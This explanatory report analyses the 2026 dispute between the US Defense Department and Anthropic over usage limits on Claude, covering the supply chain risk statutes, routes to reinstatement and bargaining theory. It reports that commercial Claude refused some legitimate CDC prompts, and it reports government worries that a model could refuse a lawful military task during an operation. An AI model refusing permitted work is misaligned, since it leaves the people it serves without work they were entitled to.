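# Supplier Competition and Bargaining Power in Military AI Risk Decisions

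## What is being bargained over when a defence department buys AI?

Armed forces now buy advanced artificial intelligence from private companies, usually as access to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Such a model can sort intelligence reports, write code, help plan operations or carry out long tasks with little supervision. Only a few companies make these models. A defence department that wants one must agree with the developer on a price and on what the military may use the model for. It must also decide whether the company is safe to rely on. These decisions affect one another, and the presence of rival suppliers affects all of them.

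The main example is the 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and the court papers use that name.) The department wanted the right to use Claude for anything the law allows, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This is a formal finding that buying from a source endangers national security systems, and it allows the government to exclude that source. Anthropic sued in two courts and has so far won in one and lost in the other. The case it lost is still open. In November, the government urged the court not to rehear it, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

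The argument was about permission, and money seems to have played little part. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, count Anthropic among four American companies that signed contracts of up to $200 million each with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic's contract ran for two years, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year. The company's annualised revenue had reached $14 billion by February 2026.

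### From the developer to the classified network

A military analyst who uses Claude relies on several companies at once. One of them, Anthropic, trains the model and makes separate versions, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic trained it to handle classified material better than ordinary Claude, which may refuse to work with such material. Only agencies working in classified environments could get Claude Gov at its launch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025).

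A cloud company, here Amazon Web Services, supplies the computers that run the model. A prime contractor holds the main contract with the government and brings in other firms' products under it. In Claude's case, the best-known prime contractor is Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. In March 2026, Manson and Eastland reported in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk* that Claude was among the models inside Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that military operators in the Middle East use widely.

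The software has to run on a network cleared for secret data. Palantir was to offer Claude on a system rated Impact Level 6, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). That rating covers classified material up to one level below top secret (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version of Anthropic's model before it goes into use. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Once deployed, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic must train and deliver a new model. Judge Rita Lin set out these facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the government offered no evidence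 against them.

So in practice the developer's technical influence ends at delivery, but its contract terms continue to apply. The companies whose platforms carried Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to Anthropic's conditions, so the military was working under terms that another company had accepted. A Pentagon ban on Claude likewise has to extend to the contracts of every supplier that has built Claude into something it sells to the department.

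Several officials are involved. A contracting officer signs and administers each contract. The chief information officer is responsible for the department's computer systems and can order a product removed from them. Three under secretaries also take part: the one for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying; the one for intelligence, who has a role in assessing supply chain risks under the department's rules; and the one for research and engineering. The Secretary, Pete Hegseth, makes the final decision.

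Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was the Pentagon's chief negotiator with Anthropic, according to the company's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). He also wrote the four-page memorandum on why the company was a risk. The under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer attached the memorandum to their recommendation, and Hegseth signed the designation. The chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and contracting officers had the same period to make their contracts comply.

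### Usage policies and the any-lawful-use term

A usage policy is the set of contract terms listing what an AI supplier's model may not be used for. Anthropic's lawyers say the company has never offered any customer a model without one. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, certain kinds of intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It never allowed lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

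An any-lawful-use term removes the list and lets the government use the model for any lawful purpose, with no added limits from the supplier. The Pentagon asked Anthropic for such a term in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. That platform is meant to bring generative AI to the department's 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The term would also have covered the department's contractors and subcontractors. In a strategy memorandum dated 9 January, Hegseth then told officials to write the term into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026).

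The two sides disagree about who should set limits where the law is silent or out of date, though neither says that the military may break the law. A senior defence official told Manson and Eastland that a vendor which restricts lawful use of a critical capability is inserting itself into the chain of command. This objection rests on accountability. Unlike a software company, officers and officials answer to voters through the President.

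Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Michael that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind, and that a model could gather more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, the company argued from its knowledge of how Claude failed that the model was not dependable enough to kill without human control.

These arguments would still apply if the department changed supplier. An any-lawful-use term settles who decides how the model may be used, but it doesn't establish whether the model can do the task well.

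The usage policy is only one of the controls on what Claude will do. Anthropic also shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and the commercial version has monitoring software that can intervene during use. (Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which cannot intervene and whose scores Anthropic cannot see.) A government could therefore get exactly the clause it wants and still find that the model refuses a task. A model may also perform a task that the contract forbids.

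### Three meanings of "risk"

That gap between contract and behaviour is one reason the word "risk" causes so much trouble. Officials and lawyers use it for at least three different things, and each calls for a different kind of mitigation (bringing a risk down to an acceptable level).

One danger is tampering. A supplier, or a foreign government with power over it, could hide a back door in the product, steal data through it or sabotage it. Congress, for example, banned federal agencies from using software from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company, out of fear that the Russian government would exploit the access it gave. Better contract terms don't protect against this, because a saboteur would sign them and then break them. The buyer has to either exclude the supplier or inspect the product and cut the supplier's access so thoroughly that nothing remains to exploit.

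Performance is a separate concern, because the model could make a mistake or refuse a legitimate request without anyone intending harm. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to adapt the model's use to the agency's work. The natural remedies for such problems are testing, retraining, a different version or a human check. Changing supplier may achieve little, since government lawyers conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings users cannot inspect.

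The remaining kind comes from the contract's terms, which can forbid a use the military wants even though the model works and nobody has interfered with it. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes a system in which Claude identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the weapon. Anthropic's policy forbids this. A buyer who objects can renegotiate, buy that capability elsewhere, or keep Claude for everything else.

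In November 2026, Michael told the business channel CNBC that Anthropic was a risk because its terms of service forbid weapons development and battlefield management, while the Pentagon's supply chain is full of weapons developers, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That list is wider than the two limits Anthropic had held out for in February.

The government has a serious argument that these categories overlap. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models as well as writing them into contracts, so a model might refuse a prohibited use during a military operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas on the worry that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI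 Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor that can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational danger even if it intends no sabotage.

Anthropic replies that its usage policy for the Pentagon is only a contract, which it has no technical means of enforcing after deployment, and that the government tests every model before deploying it. Its lawyers add that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms. The point about testing is good but limited, because tests catch only the refusals that testers think to provoke, and a rare combat situation might produce one that nobody had tested for. But the Pentagon did not make that argument when it designated the company, and Lin found nothing in its record on why its own testing would be insufficient to reveal hidden biases or changes in behaviour.

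### A customer that is also the judge

Each side in a negotiation like this wants leverage, which is the ability to get better terms because it would lose less than the other side by refusing a deal. Leverage depends heavily on each side's outside option, which is what it would have without a deal. The Pentagon's outside option is other companies' models, and Anthropic's is its commercial customers.

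An outside option is worth less to a buyer when switching suppliers is hard. The switching cost is the money, time and capability lost in replacing one supplier with another, and in early 2026 the Pentagon's was considerable. Until shortly before the designation, Claude had been the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, and American forces were using it in operations against Iran. Hegseth allowed six months for the change. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September the department expected to finish moving its classified work the following month. Replacing the software may be the quicker part, since Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* warned that retraining the people who had come to rely on Claude would take much longer.

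A defence department that dislikes a supplier's terms can leave, as any customer can, but it can also designate the supplier a danger. Other companies must then stop using the supplier's product in their defence work, which makes the supplier's alternatives to a deal worse. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the disputed contract. This is the company's own estimate, made for a lawsuit, but even a fraction of that loss would give the threat of designation more weight in the negotiation than the money the Pentagon was offering.

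The central problem is that the department is both a customer seeking better terms and the judge of whether the supplier is safe and, later, whether it has done enough to reduce the risk. There are decent reasons for this arrangement. The military knows its own systems and bears the consequences if they fail, and a negotiation can reveal facts about a supplier that no security check would. Michael wrote in the March memorandum that Anthropic had gone from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an unacceptable threat during the talks. The Pentagon may have learned something alarming, or it may simply have been losing patience as a customer, and his statement is consistent with both.

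Asking what would remove the risk is a partial test of what the risk is. In February Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the any-lawful-use term or face designation. That offer makes sense if the danger lay in the contract terms, since accepting the clause would remove it, but signing would not remove a danger of sabotage. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the Washington ruling, feared that any contractor would now have to choose between meeting the Secretary's demands and risking a designation.

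### The 2026 dispute in five dates

- 24 February: Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses or face designation, and on the 27th he announces the designation on X.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252) and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713). The company receives the notices the next day.
- 27 August: Judge Lin, in San Francisco, strikes down the Section 3252 designation.
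- 25 September: the D.C. Circuit upholds the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one.
- 13 October: Anthropic asks the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

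## By what rules can a supplier be excluded, and later cleared?

The two statutes that Hegseth used against Anthropic both allow the head of an agency to exclude a supplier from certain government purchases, and require a written finding that no milder measure would be enough. But they cover different suppliers and purchases, and only Section 4713 gives the supplier a chance to respond. Congress wrote little in either statute about how an excluded supplier gets back in.

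### "An adversary" or "any person"

Section 3252 is the older of the two powers. Congress created it in the defence authorisation act for 2011, worried that a global market in information technology had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The current text, the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" the system, to spy on or degrade it. Congress did not define "adversary". In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions to its staff listed the likely culprits as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", a phrase that Judge Lin quoted in the Northern District of California order.

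Section 4713, titled *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* in the U.S. Code, dates from 2018 and is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Its definition of supply chain risk closely follows the earlier one in Section 3252, but a few changes later proved important. The risk can come from "any person", the harmful acts now include "extract data", and the list ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert".

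Under Section 4713, the government does not have to show that a supplier had a bad motive, because the D.C. Circuit majority read "manipulate" in the neutral sense of handling or adjusting a system, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The word can also mean turning a system against its owner, as "subvert" does, and the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously" favour that hostile sense.

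The statutes also cover different purchases. Section 3252 applies to national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command or weapons, and to information technology that the department buys to put inside them. Section 4713 applies to nearly anything with a computer in it, as well as cloud services, telecommunications equipment and ordinary software. A payroll program would normally fall under Section 4713 but not Section 3252. Any executive agency can use Section 4713, but only the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can use Section 3252.

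Within those limits, both statutes give officials much the same powers. They can reject a bidder that fails a supply chain qualification or scores badly on supply chain risk when they compare bids. They can also refuse to let a contractor use a particular subcontractor. Section 4713 also lets them find that a company is not a "responsible source", the basic standard every federal contractor has to meet.

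All these powers concern government purchases, and neither statute lets the Secretary forbid defence contractors to deal with a company in their other business. Hegseth had ordered this in a February post on X, but government lawyers conceded in California that no statute supported the order. The boundary is still unclear in practice. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, the department has suggested that contractors may not use excluded products on certain systems even for work outside a government contract. Steptoe thinks this may go beyond the statute.

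### Who recommends, assesses and decides

Until December 2024, a designation under Section 3252 had to involve three senior officials besides the Secretary. The under secretary for intelligence assessed the risk. The under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer made a joint recommendation based on that assessment, and the acquisition under secretary also had to agree to the written determination. Congress then removed these requirements, along with a limit on how far down the Secretary could delegate the decision. The Secretary now only has to consult "procurement or other relevant officials".

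The department's procurement regulation kept part of the older arrangement. When Lin ruled in August 2026, the regulation still called for a joint recommendation based on a risk assessment by the intelligence under secretary. A department must follow its regulations while they are in force but can rewrite them, so the buyer now controls whether intelligence officials must assess the supplier. In Anthropic's case, the assessment came from Michael's office instead.

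Under Section 4713, the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must jointly recommend the exclusion. Their recommendation must include a review of "any risk assessment made available" by a central agency that shares supply chain information, but Section 4713 does not require the central agency to produce one. The head of the agency excluding the supplier must consult the chief information security officer before deciding. The head can delegate the decision only to officials no more than one level below the deputy secretary, which at the Pentagon would include the under secretaries. Neither statute requires the people who assess a supplier to be different from the people who negotiate with it.

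### The finding on less intrusive measures

Under both statutes, the decision-maker must find in writing that national security requires the exclusion as a way of lowering supply chain risk, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" for doing so. The second requirement is the closest either statute comes to a rule about mitigation. If testing or a technical control would deal with the risk, the agency should use it and keep the supplier.

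Congress gave no examples of such measures, though more testing, a human check or a second supplier for the forbidden tasks would all seem to qualify. It also did not specify how far a measure has to reduce the risk. The phrase is more naturally read as meaning measures that would bring the risk down to an acceptable level, because almost any precaution reduces a risk a little, and on a literal reading an agency could hardly ever exclude anyone. Both statutes let the official who wants to exclude the supplier decide what level is acceptable. "Reasonably available" gives that official still more discretion, since an extra six months of testing might be reasonable in peacetime but useless during a war.

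The main safeguard is that the agency must explain an exclusion to Congress. Its notice to the relevant committees must discuss the less intrusive measures it considered and why they were not reasonably available. Under Section 4713, the notice must also contain the joint recommendation, and the agency must report every year on its use of the power. The committees have no vote on an exclusion, so their influence depends on what they learn from these notices and reports. Lin found that Hegseth's letters to the committees about Anthropic described no alternatives the department had considered.

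### Notice, urgency and the courts

The Secretary does not have to warn a supplier before excluding it under Section 3252. He can also keep his reasons secret if he finds that disclosing them would endanger national security more than withholding them. In that case nobody can contest the exclusion through a bid protest, the usual way to challenge a contract award. Lin presumed that Congress left out the ordinary hearing because most adversaries are foreign and have no right to one. But an American company has constitutional rights to due process, whatever the statute allows.

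Section 4713 lets a supplier respond in writing before an agency decides whether to exclude it. The agency must tell the company that it is considering a recommendation to exclude it, and disclose as much of the supporting information as security allows. The company then has 30 days to submit evidence and argument, which the head of the agency must consider before making the determination.

In cases of "urgent national security interest", the head of an agency can exclude a supplier first and hear from it afterwards, but only as far as the urgency requires. Hegseth invoked this exception against Anthropic, the National Law Review reported. The written finding on less intrusive measures must still come before the exclusion. The agency must act within 60 days of its determination and notify Congress within seven days of acting. Then, "as soon as practicable", it must carry out the steps it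 skipped, consider the supplier's reply and change the determination where appropriate.

A reply sent after the exclusion helps a supplier less than one sent before it, because by then the official has committed himself in public and the supplier's customers may already be leaving. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argued that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's protections. It also objected that the majority had treated the missing steps as harmless because they "would not have affected" his decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. There is a case for skipping advance notice, since a supplier planning sabotage could use 30 days' warning to do damage. That case is weaker when the government keeps using the product for six months, as the Pentagon planned to do with Claude, although removing it abruptly would also have been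 dangerous.

The two statutes also lead to different courts, which is why Anthropic's dispute became two cases. A company excluded under FASCSA can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Section 3252 has no review procedure of its own, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that section in a federal trial court, relying on the Constitution and the general law on agency decisions.

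A supplier can win in court without being cleared. A judge can strike down an exclusion because the agency misread the statute or gave poor reasons, but the ruling doesn't certify that the supplier is safe or oblige anyone to buy from it. Lin's preliminary injunction in March explicitly left the Pentagon free to move to other AI suppliers by lawful means.

### How a supplier gets cleared

Just Security, an online law journal, found no public record of the Pentagon designating any company under Section 3252 before Anthropic. The department does not have to disclose such designations, so it may have made others in secret. If it ever lifted one, outsiders would not know on what grounds.

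Section 3252 has no procedure for reconsidering an exclusion, no periodic review and no expiry date. The Pentagon's letter gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal, although Section 3252 did not require this. Lin described the exclusion as permanent.

Section 4713 gives a supplier the legal right to reply within 30 days, and in an urgent case the reply serves as a request for reconsideration. Congress provided no separate reviewer, so the request goes back to the head of the agency that made the decision, who must consider it "promptly" but has no fixed deadline. Hegseth formally refused Anthropic's request on 3 June, three months after the designation, according to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026). Anthropic filed a second petition, which the D.C. Circuit joined to the first later that month.

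Hegseth's refusal cited "pre-deployment risks" in Anthropic's products, "the loss of trust" and other factors, which he wrote "were and remain sufficient" to support the original determination, as quoted in *Hegseth doubles down on Anthropic's security risk designation* (2026). That wording combines two questions. Whether the designation was justified in March depends on what the Pentagon knew then, but whether Anthropic was still a risk in June depends partly on what the company had done or offered since. A supplier can reduce a pre-deployment risk, for example by accepting more tests. What would restore lost trust is much harder to know, and neither statute contains a standard for judging it.

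Anthropic's next chance to be cleared is a yearly review. Section 4713 requires the head of an agency to review all determinations made under it every year and "promptly amend any covered procurement action as appropriate". The first review of Anthropic's designation should therefore come by about March 2027. Congress gave the supplier no role in the review, and the agency does not have to invite new evidence, apply a particular standard, publish the result or give reasons for leaving an exclusion in place. A Secretary could comply by rereading the file and changing nothing. The power to exclude under Section 4713 expires at the end of 2033, but the section does not specify what happens then to exclusions already in force.

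Neither statute defines how much mitigation is enough. A related provision, the U.S. Code's *Requirements for executive agencies*, makes each agency head responsible for assessing supply chain risk and for "avoiding, mitigating, accepting, or transferring" it as appropriate. So an agency can lawfully accept a known risk, and the person who may exclude the supplier also decides whether to accept that risk.

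Another part of the 2018 law comes closer to giving excluded suppliers a way to be cleared. It concerns the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Functions and authorities*, the Council's work includes recommending standards for mitigating supply chain risks. The Council can also recommend orders that exclude a source from many agencies at once. Where practicable, it is supposed to describe steps the source could take to have the recommendation withdrawn, but it can decline to do so, and no court can review that decision. The officials who issue the orders must review them at least once a year and can rescind them. Hegseth acted under Section 4713 instead, so Anthropic did not have even this limited right to a list of steps.

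Officials have reasons to avoid a published standard. A hostile supplier could study the criteria and satisfy them on paper while keeping a back door in its product. Threats also change faster than regulations, and the evidence behind a decision may be secret. These reasons are stronger when officials suspect a supplier of foreign sabotage than when the complaint is about a contract clause that both sides have read.

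The lack of a standard also lets the government change what it wants from the supplier. In February it wanted Anthropic to accept the any-lawful-use term. Later, in the California case, government lawyers argued that the danger existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", because Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it. The Pentagon could still decide that accepting the term is enough, and Anthropic's rivals and Congress would have no statutory benchmark for judging whether the risk had fallen.

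Even the formal status of the exclusion is hard for outsiders to check. Steptoe noted in October that the department had still not posted an exclusion order on the System for Award Management, the government's public contractor database. Another law firm's alert, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (National Law Review, 2026), advised contractors to treat the restriction as active until a court or the agency modifies it.

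### Debarment and foreign ownership

Federal agencies have much more experience readmitting suppliers under two other systems. One is debarment, the ordinary procedure for barring a contractor from federal contracts, usually after fraud or seriously bad performance. The procedure is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the government began rewriting in 2025. Details may still change, but Lin cited the debarment provisions as current law in August 2026.

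A debarring official appointed by the agency head must decide whether the contractor is "presently responsible", meaning whether the government can safely do business with it now. Past misconduct counts as evidence, but officials may not use debarment as a punishment. The contractor gets notice of the reasons and 30 days to respond, and the agency usually has to hold a hearing if important facts are in dispute. Companies can tell in advance what will help their case, because the regulation lists factors in a contractor's favour, such as self-reporting the problem, cooperating with investigators, disciplining those responsible and introducing better controls.

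Debarment usually lasts no more than three years, and the official can shorten it for reasons such as new evidence, a genuine change of ownership or management, or the removal of whatever caused it. The official can also settle the matter through an administrative agreement that keeps the contractor eligible in return for commitments such as staff training or an outside monitor. In urgent cases an agency can suspend a contractor at once and hear its reply afterwards, much as under Section 4713. But a suspension normally ends after 12 months, or 18 at most, unless the government starts legal proceedings.

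The other system covers American companies that do classified work but have foreign owners. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, assesses whether a foreign owner could gain unauthorised access to secrets or harm the company's work on classified contracts. The review does not require any wrongdoing. The company proposes a plan to reduce the foreign influence, and the agency decides whether the plan is strong enough.

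The available measures become stricter as the owner's control increases:

- A foreign shareholder with too small a stake to appoint a director may need only a board resolution, in which the company formally undertakes to keep that shareholder away from classified information.
- A foreign owner with a seat on the board but no effective control calls for a security control agreement, which adds at least one approved outside director and government oversight.
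- A foreign owner with effective control calls for a special security agreement, which limits the owner's involvement in classified work and can restrict the company's access to the most sensitive information.
- Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the owner hands nearly all its control to security-cleared American citizens and keeps little more than the financial benefits of ownership.

The company can usually keep its clearance while it negotiates if classified information is not at risk. Once an agreement is in place, the agency reviews compliance every year and can demand a stricter measure if the ownership changes. Anthropic received a top secret facility clearance after an 18-month examination by the agency, which did not concern a foreign owner. The limits on Claude's use were already in force at the time.

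| Procedure | Who decides | Standard | Supplier's right to reply | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 | Secretary of Defense, or of the Army, Navy or Air Force | Exclusion is necessary to reduce a risk from "an adversary", and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | None in the statute; the Pentagon offered Anthropic 30 days | None in the statute |
| Section 4713 | Head of the agency, or a very senior delegate | The same findings, for a risk from "any person" | 30 days before the decision, or afterwards in urgent cases | Yearly review, with no criteria and no stated role for the supplier |
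| Debarment | The agency's debarring official | Whether the government can safely do business with the contractor now | Notice and 30 days, with a hearing on disputed facts in most cases | Limited term, early release for listed reasons, or an administrative agreement |
| Foreign-ownership mitigation | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Whether a foreign owner could reach secrets or harm classified work | The company proposes and negotiates a plan | A measure that matches the degree of foreign control, with yearly checks |

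Debarment would fit Anthropic's case poorly, because its mitigating factors are meant for contractors that have done something wrong and can correct it, whereas Anthropic had openly declined a contract term. The foreign-ownership system is closer, because it deals with what a foreign owner might be able to do in future and lets the government keep a useful supplier while limiting the owner's influence. But that system works partly because an inspector can count the owner's shares and board seats, and refusals hidden in a model cannot be counted in the same way. A similar scale for AI suppliers would have to depend on test results, and someone would still have to decide how much testing is enough.

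## How do alternative suppliers change who gives way?

Since the statutes don't specify how much mitigation is enough, a supplier and the Pentagon may end up bargaining over it along with other terms. Who gives way then depends largely on what each side would have if the talks failed. Economists have modelled this kind of bargaining since 1950, and they usually conclude that a better rival lowers the existing supplier's price. It is harder to say whether a better rival also makes that supplier drop its usage policy.

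In this invented example, a defence department (the buyer) is negotiating with Supplier A, whose model it already uses, and Rival B is the alternative supplier. The values are in points, which stand for money, and are not estimates from the real dispute.

- A's model is worth 100 to the buyer without usage limits and 94 with them, because the limits rule out a few uses.
- Dropping the limits would cost A 10, perhaps in lost staff and customers. A has no other costs, and gets nothing if the talks fail.
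- B accepts any lawful use. After B's price and the switching costs, the buyer would get 60 from B today, and 75 once it has integrated B into its systems.

With the limits in place, the buyer and A have 94 points to share. Without the limits, they have only 90, which is 100 minus the 10 that A loses. The buyer dislikes the limits, but the two sides together are better off keeping them.

### Splitting the gain

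*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) is the standard starting point. Nash asked what deal two rational people should expect to reach if they are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences. He required that no other available deal be better for both, that people in identical positions get identical results, and that removing deals they would not have chosen anyway make no difference. The only rule that meets these conditions multiplies the two sides' gains, each measured against what that side would have without a deal, and picks the deal with the largest product. When the two can pay each other in money, they gain equally under this rule.

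In the example, the buyer would have 60 without a deal and A would have nothing. A deal that keeps the limits creates 94, a gain of 34, so each side gains 17. The buyer ends up with 77 and A with 17, which is the price. Once B is ready, the gain shrinks to 19, so the buyer gets 84.5 and A gets 9.5. The buyer saves 7.5 points because B is available, even though it never buys from B.

A keeps its limits on use in both cases. If A dropped them while B was worth 60, the buyer would get 75 instead of 77, and A would get 15 instead of 17. A buyer who demanded unlimited use could always do better by taking a discount instead, so a stronger rival lowers A's price before it weakens the safety terms.

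### Would the buyer really leave?

Later economists modelled the offers and refusals that lead to a deal, which Nash did not describe. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys the results. In the basic model, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, the two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay shrinks the value of a deal to a fraction *d* of what it was. Suppose whoever makes the offer can expect a share *x*. The other side could refuse and make the next offer itself, which is worth *dx* today, so it accepts anything from *dx* upwards. The proposer offers exactly that and keeps the rest, so 1 − *x* = *dx*, and *x* = 1/(1 + *d*). When the delays are very short, *d* is close to 1 and each side gets about half.

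An even split of 94 gives the buyer and A 47 each. The buyer can also refuse an offer and go to B, but that threat matters only if B is worth more than 47 to the buyer. If B were worth 40, A could ignore the threat, because the buyer would be worse off leaving. This is the outside option principle: an alternative affects the deal only if someone would prefer it to the deal they would otherwise get. If B is worth 60, A only has to match it, so the buyer gets 60 and A keeps 34. If B is worth 75, the buyer gets 75 and A keeps 19.

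The principle leaves the buyer with less than Nash's split does, although an improvement in B then brings the buyer the full 15 points instead of half. It also makes a rival especially useful to a buyer in a hurry, because the less patient side gets less in Rubinstein's model. A buyer twice as impatient as A, as an army at war might be, would get only about 31 points without another supplier, but still gets 60 with B available.

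Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected the two approaches by asking why the parties want to agree. They may fear that the talks will break down, for example because a contract expires or a minister loses patience. If a breakdown would leave the buyer with B, then 60 is the right starting point for Nash's split. But if the only pressure to agree comes from delay, the starting point is what each side gets during the talks, and B matters only as an alternative the buyer could leave for. A buyer that can keep using A's model during the talks is under fairly little pressure to give way unless someone sets a deadline.

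Some laboratory evidence supports the outside option principle. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, found that it predicted their subjects' deals well compared with the conventional method of treating the alternative as Nash's starting point. It also matters who can leave. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, compared bargaining where only the person refusing an offer can leave with bargaining where the proposer can leave too. In theory, the first proposer does much better when both can leave, and the results agreed once Sloof allowed for people who dislike unequal splits. An ultimatum with a deadline resembles bargaining where both can leave. But these experiments tested individuals, and a ministry negotiating over a weapons policy may behave quite differently.

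### How a buyer becomes dependent

B is worth less today than it will be later because the buyer built its systems around A. Williamson explained how this happens in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009). Some investments are specific to one relationship and lose value if used elsewhere. Staff training is an example, since people learn to work with a particular product. A buyer may start with many bidders and find at renewal that only one or two are realistic. The danger, which economists call hold-up, is that one side uses the other's dependence to demand better terms after the investment has been made.

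If the 15 points between B's two values are the cost of integration work, and A needed the same work before its first contract, the buyer would at first have valued A at 79 and B at 60. A's half of the difference would have been 9.5. By renewal the buyer has paid for A's integration but not for B's, so the difference is 34 and A's price is 17, nearly double, although its model is no better.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that a supplier's policies, updates or withdrawal of service can change what an armed force can do. A contract cannot anticipate every use that officers will want in three years, and they may have to ask the supplier about each new one. This is the best economic argument for the government's side. It is stronger for a service that the supplier runs itself than for a model like Claude Gov, which stays fixed after delivery, although the buyer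 of a fixed model will still want the next version.

Suppliers can lose bargaining power too. If A has trained a special version for one government, it can't sell that work to a bank, so the buyer can push the price down once A has spent the money. Williamson's remedy is for both sides to make commitments that are expensive to break. They might let auditors inspect their accounts, agree on a special procedure for disputes, or each put up something valuable that they would forfeit if they broke the agreement. The buyer can also ask for a less specialised product, which is easier to replace but usually performs less well.

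### Paying to keep a second supplier

Another remedy is to keep a rival supplier ready. *Back to the Future*, by Letts, McGinn and Beutel, defines second sourcing as using at least two suppliers for identical or comparable goods or services. The Pentagon has long done this with missiles and other weapons, with mixed results.

The case for having an alternative supplier is partly about information. A developer usually knows its own costs better than the government does, so it can exaggerate them. Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve*, modelled a two-stage purchase. The developer makes the first batch under contract and becomes more efficient with practice. Then a second company bids against it for the remaining production. The government can also fall back on a different, more expensive system. Under the cheapest contracts that get the developer to reveal its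 costs, a developer that reports high costs faces a credible threat that the government will cut off production. Even a poor alternative can therefore be useful if the developer believes the government would turn to it.

But a developer that expects to share production has less reason to invest in a good design. Riordan and Sappington (1989), in *Second Sourcing*, found that in their model a second source often had limited value, and in many cases left society worse off than a single supplier would. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* is somewhat more favourable to splitting an order, which in its model lowers the expected cost in some cases by keeping a competitor in business for the next round. Two suppliers may also collude. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* describes theoretical work in which split orders give them strong reasons to do so, unless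 they are unsure of each other's costs.

Evidence from actual programmes is mixed on whether using two suppliers saves money. Earlier analyses had found large savings, but *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) examined prices in four missile programmes and found that all four lost money by using two suppliers. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Pentagon largely gave up the practice in the 1990s, as budgets fell and badly run second sources caused quality problems.

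In the example, getting B ready costs the buyer 15 points and saves it 7.5 points each time it renews with A under Nash's split. The buyer breaks even after two renewals, or after one if the outside option principle holds. If the technology will be obsolete by then, the second source is a poor investment on price alone, but it may still be worthwhile as insurance against losing A.

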